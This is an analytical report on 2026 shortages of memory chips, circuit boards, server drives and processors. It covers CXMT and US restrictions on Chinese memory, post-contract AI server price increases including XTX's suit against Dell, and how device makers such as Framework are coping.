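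World supply would not necessarily shrink, though. CXMT would presumably sell the chips to Chinese customers instead, who would then need less from Samsung and SK hynix. The company that lost its supply could eventually buy the chips those customers no longer needed, but it might have to halt production for months while it negotiated the purchase and tested the chips.

Dependence would be far more serious if the big three gave up most conventional DRAM. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, sees this as a danger for Europe, which has no new memory capacity on the way. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, similarly warns that Chinese overcapacity in basic chips in general could drive other producers out of business and leave the world reliant on China.

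ChinaTalk thinks this unlikely for memory. The big three have a technical reason to keep making conventional DRAM, because they use its large-scale production to improve the yield of each new process before applying it to HBM. In 2026 they also have a financial reason, since a wafer of DDR5 may bring in more than a wafer of HBM. ChinaTalk takes more seriously the possibility that US companies, after the work of qualifying CXMT, would keep using its chips in cheaper products when the shortage ended.

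### Subsidized competition

In a letter dated July 14, 2026, two members of Congress urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick not to authorize American purchases of Chinese memory. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, wrote that the purchases would expose Western makers to "a deluge of state-subsidized Chinese memory". The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026) quotes their claim that China destroys an industry's profitability in order to dominate it.

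CXMT was not doing that in 2026. SemiAnalysis found that its average DRAM price in the first quarter was only 5–10% below those of the big three. In April, *CXMT and YMTC would not be able to relieve the memory market* reported that both Chinese companies were trying to match Korean prices. Samsung's chip division earned about nine times as much in the third quarter as CXMT raised from its share sale.

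The danger is greater in the next slump. Suppose CXMT spends 40 cents to make a gigabit and its rivals spend 30. All of them make a large profit at the third-quarter average price of $1.90. If the price fell to 35 cents, CXMT would lose money on every chip while its rivals still made a profit. A company with ordinary investors would probably cut production at that point, but CXMT has kept producing at a loss before. Its gross margin in 2023 was –113%, which means it spent $2.13 to produce each dollar of sales. If it did so again, it would push prices lower for everyone and discourage the big three from building new fabs.

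US orders placed now would do little to cause that directly. CXMT can already sell everything it makes at close to the market price, so an order from Apple would mostly displace sales to Chinese customers. The same reasoning weakens the lawmakers' claim that every purchase would directly subsidize the Chinese military's development of memory technology.

The indirect benefits to CXMT could last longer. Apple's engineers would help it meet demanding standards for heat and reliability, and ChinaTalk accepts that some of what CXMT learned could improve its HBM. Apple's approval would also reassure other foreign customers. ChinaTalk expects the gain to be modest because Chinese phone, PC and cloud companies already push CXMT beyond the industry's minimum requirements, and CXMT's main obstacle is the equipment it cannot buy.

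### What US law restricts

The most concrete risk for a buyer is legal. Several US measures name the two companies, but most do not stop a private firm from buying their chips.

| Measure | CXMT | YMTC | Effect on a private US buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" | Listed | Listed | No general ban on purchases, but damage to reputation and a risk of further measures |
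| Commerce Department's Entity List | Not listed | Listed since December 2022 | No ban on purchases, but a license to send the company controlled goods or technology |
| Defense act for fiscal 2023 | Covered | Covered | Limits on selling products with these chips to the federal government |

The Pentagon added CXMT to its list in January 2025. An update in February 2026 left out both memory makers, and S&P Global (2026) thought their removal could make it easier for American manufacturers to buy from them. The government withdrew that update, and in June the Pentagon kept CXMT on the list after a review, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). Phone makers often choose parts many months before a product goes on sale, so such reversals are a serious problem even when no rule bans the part.

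The Entity List can do more harm than its formal scope suggests. Qualifying a supplier usually means exchanging technical information, some of which may need an export license. A listed chipmaker also has trouble getting American machines and spare parts, which could reduce its customers' supply. In 2022, Apple dropped a plan to put YMTC's NAND in iPhones after objections in Congress. Akhter reports that this time Apple asked the US government for assurances that future sanctions would not cut off its supply from CXMT.

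AppleMagazine, citing a Reuters report from June 2026, wrote that the US government had put off adding CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. Moolenaar and Whitesides asked Lutnick to speed up a review of CXMT, tighten the restrictions on YMTC, and work with South Korea, Japan and the European Union to keep both companies out of allied supply chains.

They also asked for a ban on buying the companies' memory for AI systems, data centers, federal information technology and critical infrastructure. That list does not include ordinary phones or home computers, so Apple's plan could go ahead under the ban as written, but adding CXMT to the Entity List might still block it.

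The limits on federal purchases are already law and due to take effect on December 23, 2027. *The U.S. Moves Once Again to Ban Chinese Memory*, by Zuhair, explains that they could affect consumer products too. To keep Chinese chips out of the machines it sells to federal agencies, a PC maker could run separate production lines and track which modules went where, or it could avoid that work by not using the chips in any of its products. HP's reported plan to use CXMT chips only outside the United States would simplify the separation.

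### CXMT's lawsuit

CXMT sued the Pentagon on August 28, 2026, to get off the Section 1260H list. AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) reported that the Pentagon declined to comment. CXMT says it has no affiliation with the Chinese military and makes its chips "for civilian and commercial use", according to The News International's *CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese Military Company' blacklist designation* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting* reported that CXMT also argues its products follow JEDEC's civilian standard.

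The argument about standards is good evidence that the chips are ordinary commercial goods. It is less useful for deciding whether CXMT has military ties, because an army can use standard DDR5 too. State investment funds own more than 30% of the company, but that alone does not prove a link to the military either.

Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, expects the case to test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator justify a listing. He thinks judges have become willing to examine the government's evidence, according to *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026). In November the Pentagon removed the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec from the list under a court order, according to *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times. The judge found that officials had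 confused the share of a fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned.

That error concerned one company's ownership, so it does not show that the evidence against CXMT is weak. A win for CXMT would remove one of the lawmakers' grounds for adding it to the Entity List, but it would not lift the limits on federal purchases, which Congress set separately.

### Could Chinese chips ease the shortage?

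CXMT is already easing the shortage, whether or not US companies buy its chips. When Lenovo or Xiaomi buys memory from CXMT, it needs less from Samsung, which leaves more for other buyers. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's share of bit shipments to rise from 9% in 2025 to 12% in 2027. If total shipments worldwide grow 20% a year, CXMT will provide almost a fifth of the increase over those two years. Without its expansion, world supply in 2027 would be about 6% lower.

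SemiAnalysis includes this growth in its forecast and still expects DRAM supply to fall short of demand by a low- to mid-teens percentage in 2027. If the shortfall is 13% of demand, CXMT would have to more than double its output to fill it. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's wafer capacity to grow by only a fifth that year and over a third of the added wafers to go to HBM, partly because the Chinese government wants more memory for the country's own AI processors.

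Letting US companies buy Chinese memory chips would not create extra chips in the short run. ChinaTalk mentions a "naive" calculation in which access to CXMT raises the supply of conventional DRAM by over 25%, but that could only describe the supply available to American buyers, because the world total already includes CXMT's output.

Chinese customers would also have first claim on much of this supply. According to the controller maker Silicon Motion, state guidance secures memory for China's own module and SSD makers (Shilov, 2026, *Chinese makers of DRAM modules, SSDs have a serious advantage*). In November CXMT's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, told investors that the company had signed long-term agreements with several major customers (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). More chips might become available for export if Chinese cloud providers cut their orders.

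ChinaTalk roughly estimates that using CXMT chips could reduce coming price increases by 5–15%. If that means prices would be 5–15% lower than otherwise, the chips for a 32 GB DDR5 module, which cost $768 in September, would be $38 to $115 cheaper. If it means only that the increases would be 5–15% smaller, a 12% rise would shrink to 10–11%, saving about $5 to $14 on the same chips. The lower figures are more plausible while CXMT is sold out and charging nearly as much as its rivals.

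## AI server prices raised after contracts were signed

The Financial Times reported on November 22, 2026 that some companies that ordered AI servers later had to pay up to 45% more than the agreed price. It named Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Lenovo and Supermicro as sellers. TechRadar covered the story three days later in *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices* (Amir, 2026). The headline left out "up to", which made 45% look like the usual increase.

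ICTjournal's *Serveurs IA* (2026), a Swiss summary of the newspaper's report, lists increases of 25%, 30% and, in some cases, 45%, which sellers demanded as delivery approached. One of the newspaper's sources also estimated that market prices had risen by at least 20–30% for servers with Nvidia's AI processors (GPUs) and had at least tripled for some CPU nodes, which are servers without AI processors.

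The customers included the trading firms Jane Street, Optiver and Hudson River Trading. Such firms build their own data centers for research and data processing, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drasztikus áremelés az AI-szerverek piacán* (2026). They mostly paid the higher prices, and Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, quotes the explanation that "the compute is valuable".

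*Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro Are Hiking AI Server Prices* (Faisal, 2026) reports that HPE and Supermicro declined to comment and that Dell and Lenovo did not respond. The buyers did not confirm their contract terms either, so it is unclear how many of the contracts allowed the increases. One person familiar with the deals said the price in a new contract is now only a rough guide, with no limit on how far it can rise before delivery.

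### XTX's lawsuit against Dell

The details of one dispute are public because it went to court. In November 2025 the British trading group XTX agreed to buy 1,680 servers with Nvidia GPUs from Dell for about $549 million, or roughly $327,000 each. XTX says it also agreed to pay $5 million above the quoted price to protect itself from later increases. Delivery slipped by two months, and Dell then asked for another $62–70 million because components had become more expensive, according to the Irish Examiner's *Dell sued over $70m price increase for data centre servers*. Dell also suggested it might ask for more later.

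XTX sued in Ireland in June 2026. It put $70 million into escrow, to be held until the dispute is over, so that Dell would deliver the servers in the meantime. The High Court adjourned the case to December.

Dell disputes XTX's claims. It said it was not willing to lose tens of millions of dollars on the deal, and that other customers had gone to rival suppliers but returned and accepted its new prices.

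Dell demanded an increase of 11–13% of the original price, far less than 45%. The $5 million was less than 1% of the price. If the $5 million did fix the price, XTX paid very little for protection against an increase that turned out to be 12 to 14 times that amount.

### How a price can change after an order

A large server sale usually begins with a quote that is valid for a limited time. For example, Dell (2025) gave Williamson County in Texas 30 days to accept a quote of $476,782. As memory prices rose, some sellers shortened that period. HPE cut it from 30 days to 14 for some servers in February 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Lenovo had warned customers that all its current server and PC quotes would expire on January 1.

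A quote that expires quickly protects the seller only until the customer places an order. After that, the seller needs a clause that lets it change the price. 冀 (2026), in *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价，算力争夺战正在改写采购规则*, found such clauses in the standard terms of several server makers.

| Seller | When the price can rise after an order | What can protect the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Dell | Before shipment, if materials run short or costs rise; Dell may also cancel | A separate written agreement |
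| Lenovo | If its costs change significantly, even after it has charged the customer | A separate written agreement |
| HPE | Before shipment, if component costs rise | Since August, a fixed price on orders under $1 million placed through resellers |

An older version of Dell's *Commercial Terms of Sale* already let the company change quoted prices because of shortages or higher manufacturing costs. The US terms dated November 13, 2026 also let it change prices on accepted orders.

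HPE has partly reversed its policy. In June it went back to 30-day quotes for resellers, and in August it restored price protection on their orders of up to $1 million. That amount would buy only three servers at the price XTX agreed, so the change does little for anyone building an AI data center.

The long wait for delivery makes these clauses expensive for buyers. Dell (2026) had $132.3 billion of AI orders waiting at the end of October, six times the value of the AI servers it sold in the previous three months. At that pace, a new order would wait about a year and a half. A seller that fixes its price for that long risks losing money if memory prices rise, unless it has already bought the chips or capped their price. Dell built up its inventories from $10.4 billion to $29.4 billion in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dell Technologies Q3 2027* (2026). But stock ties up cash, and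 Lenovo's chief financial officer, Winston Cheng, told 冀 that this was why Lenovo was unlikely to sign two-year contracts, even though customers would wait that long.

A buyer facing an increase has few good options. If it cancels, it has to reorder at current prices and may have to wait behind other customers. A $327,000 server costs about $6,800 a month over four years, so the extra $37,000–42,000 Dell demanded per server equaled five or six months of use. A firm that expected to wait longer than that for a replacement could reasonably pay. It could also accept less memory in each server, if its programs would still run well. A lawsuit is most promising for a buyer that negotiated a fixed price in a separate agreement, because such an agreement overrides both Dell's and Lenovo's standard terms.

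### How much of the increase memory can explain

The effect on a server's price depends on how much of that price was memory when the customer ordered. If memory was 20% of the cost and then rose to 3.25 times its old price, while everything else stayed the same, the new total would be:

0.8 + 0.2 × 3.25 = 1.45

That is a 45% increase. The table shows the ratio of new to old memory prices needed to produce the increases in the Financial Times report.

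| Memory's share of the original cost | 25% increase | 30% increase | 45% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 2.25 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The contract price of a common DDR5 chip in September 2026 was 5.5 times its October 2025 level. That rise would justify a 45% increase in the price of a server even if memory was only a tenth of its original cost. For a server ordered in the summer of 2026, memory would have to be a much larger share of the cost to justify the same increase. The reports also cite JPMorgan's estimate that DRAM prices will rise more than 400% from early 2024 to the end of 2026, but only the part of that rise after a customer's order can explain a surcharge.

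HPE executives have told investors that DRAM and NAND make up more than half the materials cost of a traditional server. That share already includes much of the price rise. If memory prices had tripled by then, memory would have been about a quarter of the cost before, and the increase would have raised the total by 50%. With memory at 5.5 times its old price, CPU nodes would triple in price only if memory had been 44% of the original cost, which is possible for machines with unusually large amounts of memory.

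AI processors account for most of a GPU server's cost and come with their own HBM. The server maker adds conventional DRAM and SSDs. A machine with eight GPUs often has about 2 terabytes of DRAM. The chips for that much DDR5 cost about $9,000 in October 2025 and $49,000 in September 2026. That $40,000 increase is close to the extra amount Dell wanted from XTX for each server. XTX may have ordered a different amount of memory, and Dell made its demand by June, before chip prices had risen that far. Still, memory could plausibly account for most of Dell's increase, with SSDs and other parts making up the rest.

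### Are server makers passing on costs or raising margins?

Dell's infrastructure division, which sells servers and storage, had an operating profit of $7.1 billion on revenue of $42.0 billion from August to October 2026. Its operating margin rose to about 17%, from 12% a year earlier, mostly because overheads such as sales staff and research grew much more slowly than revenue. This suggests that profiteering was not the main cause of the increase. The table gives approximate results for the whole company, based on CBINEWS's *戴尔科技集团公布 2027 财年第三财季财报* (2026) and 凤凰网's *戴尔Q3营收549亿美元同比增103%，AI服务器收入220亿美元* (2026).

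| Dell, August to October | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $27.0 billion | $54.9 billion |
| Gross profit | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Gross margin | 21% | 21% |
| Operating expenses, share of revenue | 13% | 7% |
| Operating margin | 8% | 14% |

A steady gross margin means Dell raised prices by more than its costs rose. Suppose a server costs Dell $79 to make and sells for $100, and then memory adds $45 to the cost. At a price of $145, Dell would still make $21, but its gross margin would fall to 14%. To keep the margin at 21%, it would have to charge about $157 and make $33.

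AI servers, which typically have thin margins, also grew from about 21% of Dell's revenue to 40%. That should have lowered Dell's average margin, so some of its other products probably became more profitable. Traditional servers and networking are the most likely, since their revenue more than tripled to $15.0 billion and Dell may have built some of those servers with memory it bought before prices rose. Dell does not report margins on repriced orders separately, so it could have made no extra profit from the surcharges.

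Dell had less success with PCs, where revenue rose 3% and operating profit fell 6%. Companies that need AI servers seem more willing than PC buyers to pay for expensive memory.

HPE's results are harder to interpret. Its server revenue rose 95% to $8.8 billion in the quarter to October (Faisal, 2026, *HPE Posts Its Fastest Revenue Growth on Record*). Company-wide net profit rose from $175 million to $1.82 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *HPE's stock slides despite record revenue growth and upbeat forecast*). But net profit also depends on taxes, one-off costs and HPE's large networking business, so it is a poor guide to server margins.

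### Smaller data center builders

Price increases after signing are most dangerous for companies that borrow to buy GPU servers and rent them out. CoreWeave and Nscale, for example, borrow against their contracts with customers. If those contracts fix the rent while the server maker can still raise its price, the rental company has to absorb the increase.

For example, a builder might plan to buy $100 million of servers with $80 million of debt and $20 million of its own money. If the price rises 25% and the lender will not increase the loan, the builder has to put in $45 million instead of $20 million. If it expects to earn $27 million a year for four years after running costs, it would make $8 million before interest at the original price, but lose $4 million if the price rose 12%, about the increase Dell asked of XTX.

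Smaller builders also tend to get worse payment terms. Cheng said Lenovo gives large internet companies credit but asks some newer cloud companies to pay in advance, or keeps ownership of the GPUs until they pay. Some customers who used to want 30 days to pay now offer the full amount up front to secure their servers. Paying early may improve a buyer's place in line, but under Lenovo's standard terms it does not guarantee the price.

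Supply can be a problem even for builders with enough money. The trade publication Supply Chain Dive reported in June that Dell was prioritizing large strategic customers when memory was short.

### Owning or renting servers

A company that uses AI servers can avoid the purchase by renting them from a cloud provider. Whether that saves money depends largely on how many hours it would use its own machines. Suppose a $327,000 server lasts four years and costs $4 an hour to power, house and maintain, and that a similar one rents for $20 an hour. Ignoring interest and resale value, the break-even points would be:

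| Purchase price | Owner's cost per hour, used or not | Share of hours in use at which owning costs the same as renting |
|---|---|---|
| $327,000 | $13.33 | 67% |
| 12% higher | $14.45 | 72% |
| 45% higher | $17.53 | 88% |

A 45% increase would make renting cheaper than buying for many companies that had planned to buy. Firms that keep their servers busy almost all the time, as a trading firm's research department might, could still save money by owning them.

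Rents may rise too, though, because cloud providers also need new servers. In August, Nvidia's biggest customers learned that servers with its chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026). Providers that bought servers before the increases, or that have price ceilings in their memory agreements, can keep rents down for longer, but they may still charge as much as customers will pay. If the rent in the example rose from $20 to $24 an hour, the break-even point after a 45% increase in the purchase price would fall from 88% to 73%.

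A company that rents servers at a fixed price for two or three years leaves the provider with the risk of rising memory prices, whereas one that rents by the month could soon face the same increases as a buyer. HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, expects supplies of memory and other key components to remain tight until the end of 2028.

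## Shortages of circuit boards, server drives and processors

By November 2026, server makers were also having trouble getting circuit boards, storage drives and general-purpose processors. A memory shortage can spread to other parts in three ways. AI data centers may need more of those parts too. Manufacturers may shift capacity to more profitable AI products, leaving less for other customers. Buyers who fear running out may also order more than they need.

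### Inside a circuit board

A printed circuit board (PCB) carries a computer's chips and connects them with thin copper lines. It starts as cloth woven from glass fiber and filled with resin. Manufacturers make copper-clad laminate by bonding copper foil to both sides of a hardened sheet of this cloth, then etch away the copper they don't want. They stack several etched sheets with prepreg, which is glass cloth with half-hardened resin, and hot-press the stack into a single board.

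A typical circuit board has around 12 copper layers, while boards for AI servers are moving to 40–60 or more, according to Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026), which covers an alert from the Global Electronics Association, a trade body. A 12-layer board can be made from five double-sided laminates, six sheets of prepreg and a copper foil on each outer face. A 48-layer board of the same design needs 23 laminates and 24 sheets of prepreg, about four times as much material for the same area.

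A processor's contacts are too small and close together to connect directly to a board like this. A substrate, which is a miniature board with much finer lines, sits between them and spreads the contacts out. The substrates for large processors have a core of glass cloth and resin, with thin layers of an insulating film called Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF) on both sides. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all of it.

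### Glass, foil and film from a few suppliers

Most circuit boards use a laminate called FR-4, which absorbs too much of the very fast signals in an AI server. Boards for these servers need laminates made with glass and resin that weaken the signals less. They also need very smooth copper foil, because fast signals travel along the surface of the copper and lose strength if it is rough. Substrates need another kind of glass that hardly expands when heated. Otherwise a large substrate would bend as the processor warmed up and could break its connections.

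Few companies can make these materials. Nittobo of Japan controls roughly 90% of T-glass, the low-expansion glass used in advanced substrates, according to TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards*. In June, *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nittobo and Taiwan Glass, the two largest suppliers of high-end glass cloth, were both short of capacity. In October the chairman of Unimicron, a large Taiwanese maker of boards and substrates, warned that supplies of low-expansion glass cloth, copper-clad laminate and ABF could each fall about 20% short of demand in 2027.

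Few plants make high-end laminate, so an accident at one can affect supply. On November 4, a fire at a Panasonic plant in Hukou, Taiwan, threatened an estimated 4% of the world's high-end laminate, according to Evertiq's *PCB, copper & laminate supply update* (2026).

Substrates also ran short during the 2021 chip shortage, when Wu and Mochizuki's *Shares of this obscure chip component supplier have surged by over 1200%* (2021) described them as the latest bottleneck for carmakers and electronics companies. By August 2026, Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud providers had long-term agreements for ABF substrates up to 2028 but still worried about running out, according to DIGITIMES's *載板長約鎖定至2028還不夠 客戶重啟「合資建廠」模式* (2026). Some were again considering building factories jointly with their suppliers.

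### Board prices and delivery times

The best price figures are for FR-4 and its prepreg, the ordinary board materials. They come from Evertiq's supply update by Raymond Goh, chief operating officer of the board supplier Confidee.

| Material (January 2025 = 100) | December 2025 | November 2026 | Multiple since December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR-4 laminate, supplier A | 147 | 451 | 3.1 |
| FR-4 laminate, supplier B | 126 | 348 | 2.8 |
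| Common prepreg (type 7628) | 110 | 405 | 3.7 |

Confidee benefits if customers hurry to place orders, but its index tracks purchase prices, and other figures also show increases. One leading laminate maker has reportedly raised its prices 12 times since February 2025, by about 230% in total, or an average of roughly 10% each time. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article *AI demand triggers massive PCB shortage for PC makers* mentions a twelvefold rise in material costs, which is far too high for ordinary laminate.

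Goh blames the rise in laminate prices on a scarcity of glass cloth and factory capacity. Copper is not the cause, since its price fell 13% between October 30 and November 19 while laminate prices kept going up.

Finished boards cost more too, though by a smaller percentage. If laminate and prepreg made up 30% of a board's cost and their prices tripled, the board would cost 60% more. A board is a small part of the cost of a laptop, so memory still has a much larger effect on the retail price.

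Reported delivery times range from a month to two and a half years, partly because the reports describe different products. In March the German board maker ILFA said it was waiting about four weeks for standard FR-4 laminate, which used to arrive in a few days. A director at the chip company Broadcom said in April that the wait for boards had grown from six weeks to six months. By November the association said the wait was 16–20 weeks or more for boards with many layers.

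For most buyers of advanced boards, four to six months is a better guide to the wait than the 30 months in many headlines. That figure came from one unnamed board maker, which told Nikkei Asia that some of its orders would take that long. A week earlier, Unimicron's chairman had used the same number for production equipment. Some buyers do face waits of well over a year, since a major Chinese maker of AI boards told customers that it could not deliver before 2028 unless they ordered by July 10.

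New factories alone will not end the circuit board shortage, because they need the same glass and foil. The association estimates that companies have invested at least $10 billion in new board plants in Southeast Asia over three years, and at least as much in China. A new copper foil plant in Malaysia is not due to start production until April 2031. The association expects no meaningful relief before mid-2028.

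### Server drives

AI developers store a lot of data besides the text and images they train on. During training they regularly save a copy of the model, so that they don't lose weeks of work if the run crashes. For a model with 70 billion weights, a full copy can take up about a terabyte, because the training program keeps several extra numbers for each weight.

Models that are already in use need storage as well. The key-value cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 33 GB in Llama-3-70B. If the user comes back an hour later, the operator can either recompute the cache, which would keep two H100s busy for roughly half a minute, or load a saved copy. A server SSD that reads 10 GB a second would load the copy in just over three seconds. A hard disk drive that reads 0.3 GB a second would take almost two minutes, which is longer than recomputing the cache. Saved caches for a thousand texts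 of that length fill 33 terabytes of flash.

Server drives can use NAND from the same wafers as laptop drives. One 122-terabyte server drive contains about as much NAND as 120 one-terabyte laptop drives. A NAND maker that can sell to either market will favor the one with the higher price per bit.

The shift toward enterprise SSDs in the makers' third-quarter sales fits this pattern. NAND of all kinds cost about 4.4 times as much per bit as a year earlier, though the price of a particular server drive may have risen by more or less.

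Hard drives are much cheaper per terabyte than SSDs, so cloud providers use them for data they seldom read. Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba make almost all of them. In September 2025 TrendForce reported that the wait for the large models used in data centers had grown from a few weeks to more than a year, and that cloud providers were turning to SSDs. The wait may have changed by November 2026, but the shift to SSDs helps explain why demand for flash rose so quickly.

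A small shortage of hard drives can greatly increase demand for flash. Suppose a cloud provider wants to add 100 units of storage, 90 on hard drives and 10 on SSDs. If its suppliers deliver 10% fewer hard drives, it is 9 units short, and filling that gap with SSDs would nearly double the amount of flash it buys. Flash costs several times as much per terabyte as hard drives, so the provider might choose to keep less data instead.

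### Server processors

AI agents run their searches, code and tests on CPUs, so data centers need more CPUs per AI processor than they used to. Intel and AMD, which make most server CPUs, both reported strong demand due to agents in the third quarter, and neither could fully meet it.

Intel had more trouble with supply. Martin (2026), in *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*, reported three reasons that the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gave investors on October 29:

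- Intel's newer production process, called Intel 3, was still yielding too few good chips and taking too long.
- The whole industry was short of the advanced substrates that Intel uses to package its latest Xeon server processors.
- An explosion in October killed two workers at an Intel factory in Israel and shut it down, which will reduce shipments of older server processors in the fourth quarter.

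Only the substrate shortage results directly from the AI boom. Ordinary CPUs and AI processors use substrates from the same makers, so a CPU can be delayed because Nvidia and AMD need the same film and glass for their AI chips. Intel would have had production problems even with normal demand, though they would have mattered less.

AMD designs its processors and has other companies make them, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reported that AMD's server sales to both cloud and enterprise customers more than doubled in a year. AMD's management acknowledged that demand exceeded supply and named wafers, substrates, HBM and packaging as the limits (东方财富网, *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会*, 2026). But the company had found more supply since the summer, and it raised its forecast for server revenue growth in 2027 from more than 70% to about 100%.

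Those revenue figures reflect both higher prices and larger volumes. Server processors have no public benchmark price like the ones TrendForce publishes for memory, so the terms of sale are the clearest sign of scarcity. *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that by July, Chinese cloud and internet companies were under pressure to sign long-term supply commitments for processors that had once been plentiful.

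But an executive at an American company that builds systems with Intel chips told Martin that he had seen no such shortage. He suspected that server makers such as Dell had large enough allocations to supply ordinary business customers, while the biggest cloud companies were asking for every processor Intel had. Most of his customers were not yet building data centers for AI agents.

### How the shortages spread

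There is strong evidence that AI raised demand for all these parts, but the evidence is more mixed on whether manufacturers moved capacity and whether buyers ordered too much.

| Part | Capacity moved to AI products | Extra orders from fear |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | Strong evidence | Likely, but of unknown size |
| Enterprise SSDs | Good evidence, from the makers' changing sales mix | Little direct evidence |
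| Hard drives | Little evidence | Little direct evidence |
| Server processors | Indirect, through shared substrates | Possible |

Circuit boards are the clearest case of manufacturers moving capacity to AI products. Panasonic shifted production from FR-4 to laminates for AI servers, and the market researcher in4ma reported in July that some board makers had told existing customers they would stop making standard boards. An executive at an American PC maker told Nikkei Asia that the company was struggling to get enough boards for 2027 even though its shipments might fall again. Rising demand for PCs cannot explain that difficulty. Canon said the board shortage had doubled its expected loss of medical equipment sales to about ¥90 billion.

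Board buyers have probably also ordered more than they need. The association found that orders rose 56.1% in the year to September, while shipments rose only 13.3%. Some gap is normal when factories are full, but buyers can widen it. If a company needs 100 boards and its supplier fills only 60% of each order, it can ask for 167 and receive 100. Its orders have then risen 67%, although it needs no more boards. The association advises companies not to place the same order with several suppliers, and warns that demand could drop in 2027 if buyers start using up their stockpiles.

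The main hint of excess processor orders is the system builder's remark that cloud companies are taking whatever they can get, though they may need that many. Substitution also added to the demand for SSDs, as buyers who could not get hard drives bought SSDs instead.

### When one shortage reduces another

A shortage of one part can also lower demand for the rest, because manufacturers that can't get memory for a computer don't need a processor for it. This has clearly happened with PCs. Tan told investors that PC makers had begun to signal a slowdown because of the price and availability of memory, and Intel expected its PC chip sales to fall 20% from the third quarter to the fourth. AMD is planning for worldwide PC unit sales to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027.

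The effect is harder to find in servers, partly because buyers can adjust how much memory they install. Suppose a cloud provider planned 100 servers with one terabyte of DRAM each but can get only 80 terabytes. It could build 80 servers as planned and need 20% fewer processors and boards, or build all 100 with 0.8 terabytes each and need as many as before. Micron said in June that server buyers were choosing the second option, which helps explain how AMD could double its server sales while memory was scarce.

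Orders can also hide the effect. Suppose the provider has already ordered 100 processors but builds only 80 servers. If the processor maker can deliver 90, it will report a shortage while 10 of its processors sit unused. Delays in building data centers can likewise reduce demand for parts. Goh attributes reports of slower projects to problems with power, water and environmental permits, and still sees strong demand for AI materials. But a data center owner who has to wait a year for electricity does not need the servers yet, and may cancel or postpone orders for every part at once.

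More memory would therefore not bring an equal increase in servers if processors or boards were still scarce. The provider with 80 complete servers could get the memory for another 20 but have processors for only 10 of them. It would then buy less memory than planned, leaving more for makers of phones and PCs.

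## Device makers' search for chips and dearer holiday electronics

Makers of phones, laptops and consoles have to compete for whatever memory data centers leave. *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*, the late-November Wall Street Journal report that is the source of the nearly tenfold price figure, describes their rush for chips and its effect on holiday shoppers. Small companies have the hardest time because their orders matter little to Samsung or Micron and few of them have long-term agreements.

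### Searching for memory

Framework, a small American maker of repairable laptops, publishes regular updates on its costs. In *Navigating the volatile silicon market*, Patel (2026) explains that the company expected to pay 10–50% more in the third quarter for LPCAMM2 modules, which are removable boards of low-power DRAM. In July its supplier asked for more than twice the old price. TechSpot's *Framework nearly doubles Laptop 13 Pro memory prices overnight* reports that Framework then raised its own price for a 32 GB module from $439 to $800 and for a 64 GB module from $849 to $1,600. Both new prices were still below what Framework was paying for the modules.

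The company kept looking, and in September it found a limited quantity of cheaper Micron modules. It refunded the difference to customers who had paid the higher price, and a second shipment at the same cost arrived later that month. It also tested SSDs from new suppliers, and in June it switched to an Adata drive so much cheaper that 1 TB cost less than 500 GB of the previous model.

Other small manufacturers are ordering months ahead and testing the chips they receive to make sure they are genuine, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*. Testing is more important when buying from an unfamiliar broker, whose chips may be used or inferior ones with new markings. Larger companies have also looked for new suppliers. Barr (2026) reports in *The RAM Crisis Is Forcing PC Makers to Team Up* that HP, Acer and Asus have put small amounts of CXMT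 memory in laptops sold in Asia.

Tom's Hardware reports that many of these companies worry more about getting chips than about the price. Suppose a company has the other parts for 10,000 laptops, at $400 a set, but memory for only 6,000. It can't finish 4,000 laptops, which leaves it with $1.6 million of unused parts. Paying an extra $50 a laptop for the missing memory would cost $200,000, which may be much less than the sales it would otherwise lose.

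### What a device maker can do when memory costs more

The simplest response is to charge more. Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox Series X console from $650 to $800, according to Consumer Reports' *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?*. But a company's profit can fall even if it passes on the full increase in chip costs. If it sells 1,000 laptops at a profit of $150 each and the higher price drives away a fifth of its customers, its profit falls from $150,000 to $120,000.

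A device maker can also install less memory. When Framework's costs doubled in July, it had enough modules for its existing orders but not in the right sizes. It gave many customers who had ordered 64 GB a 32 GB module at the original 32 GB price, and gave some who had ordered 32 GB a 16 GB module. These customers paid less than they had agreed to, but their computers could handle less work at once.

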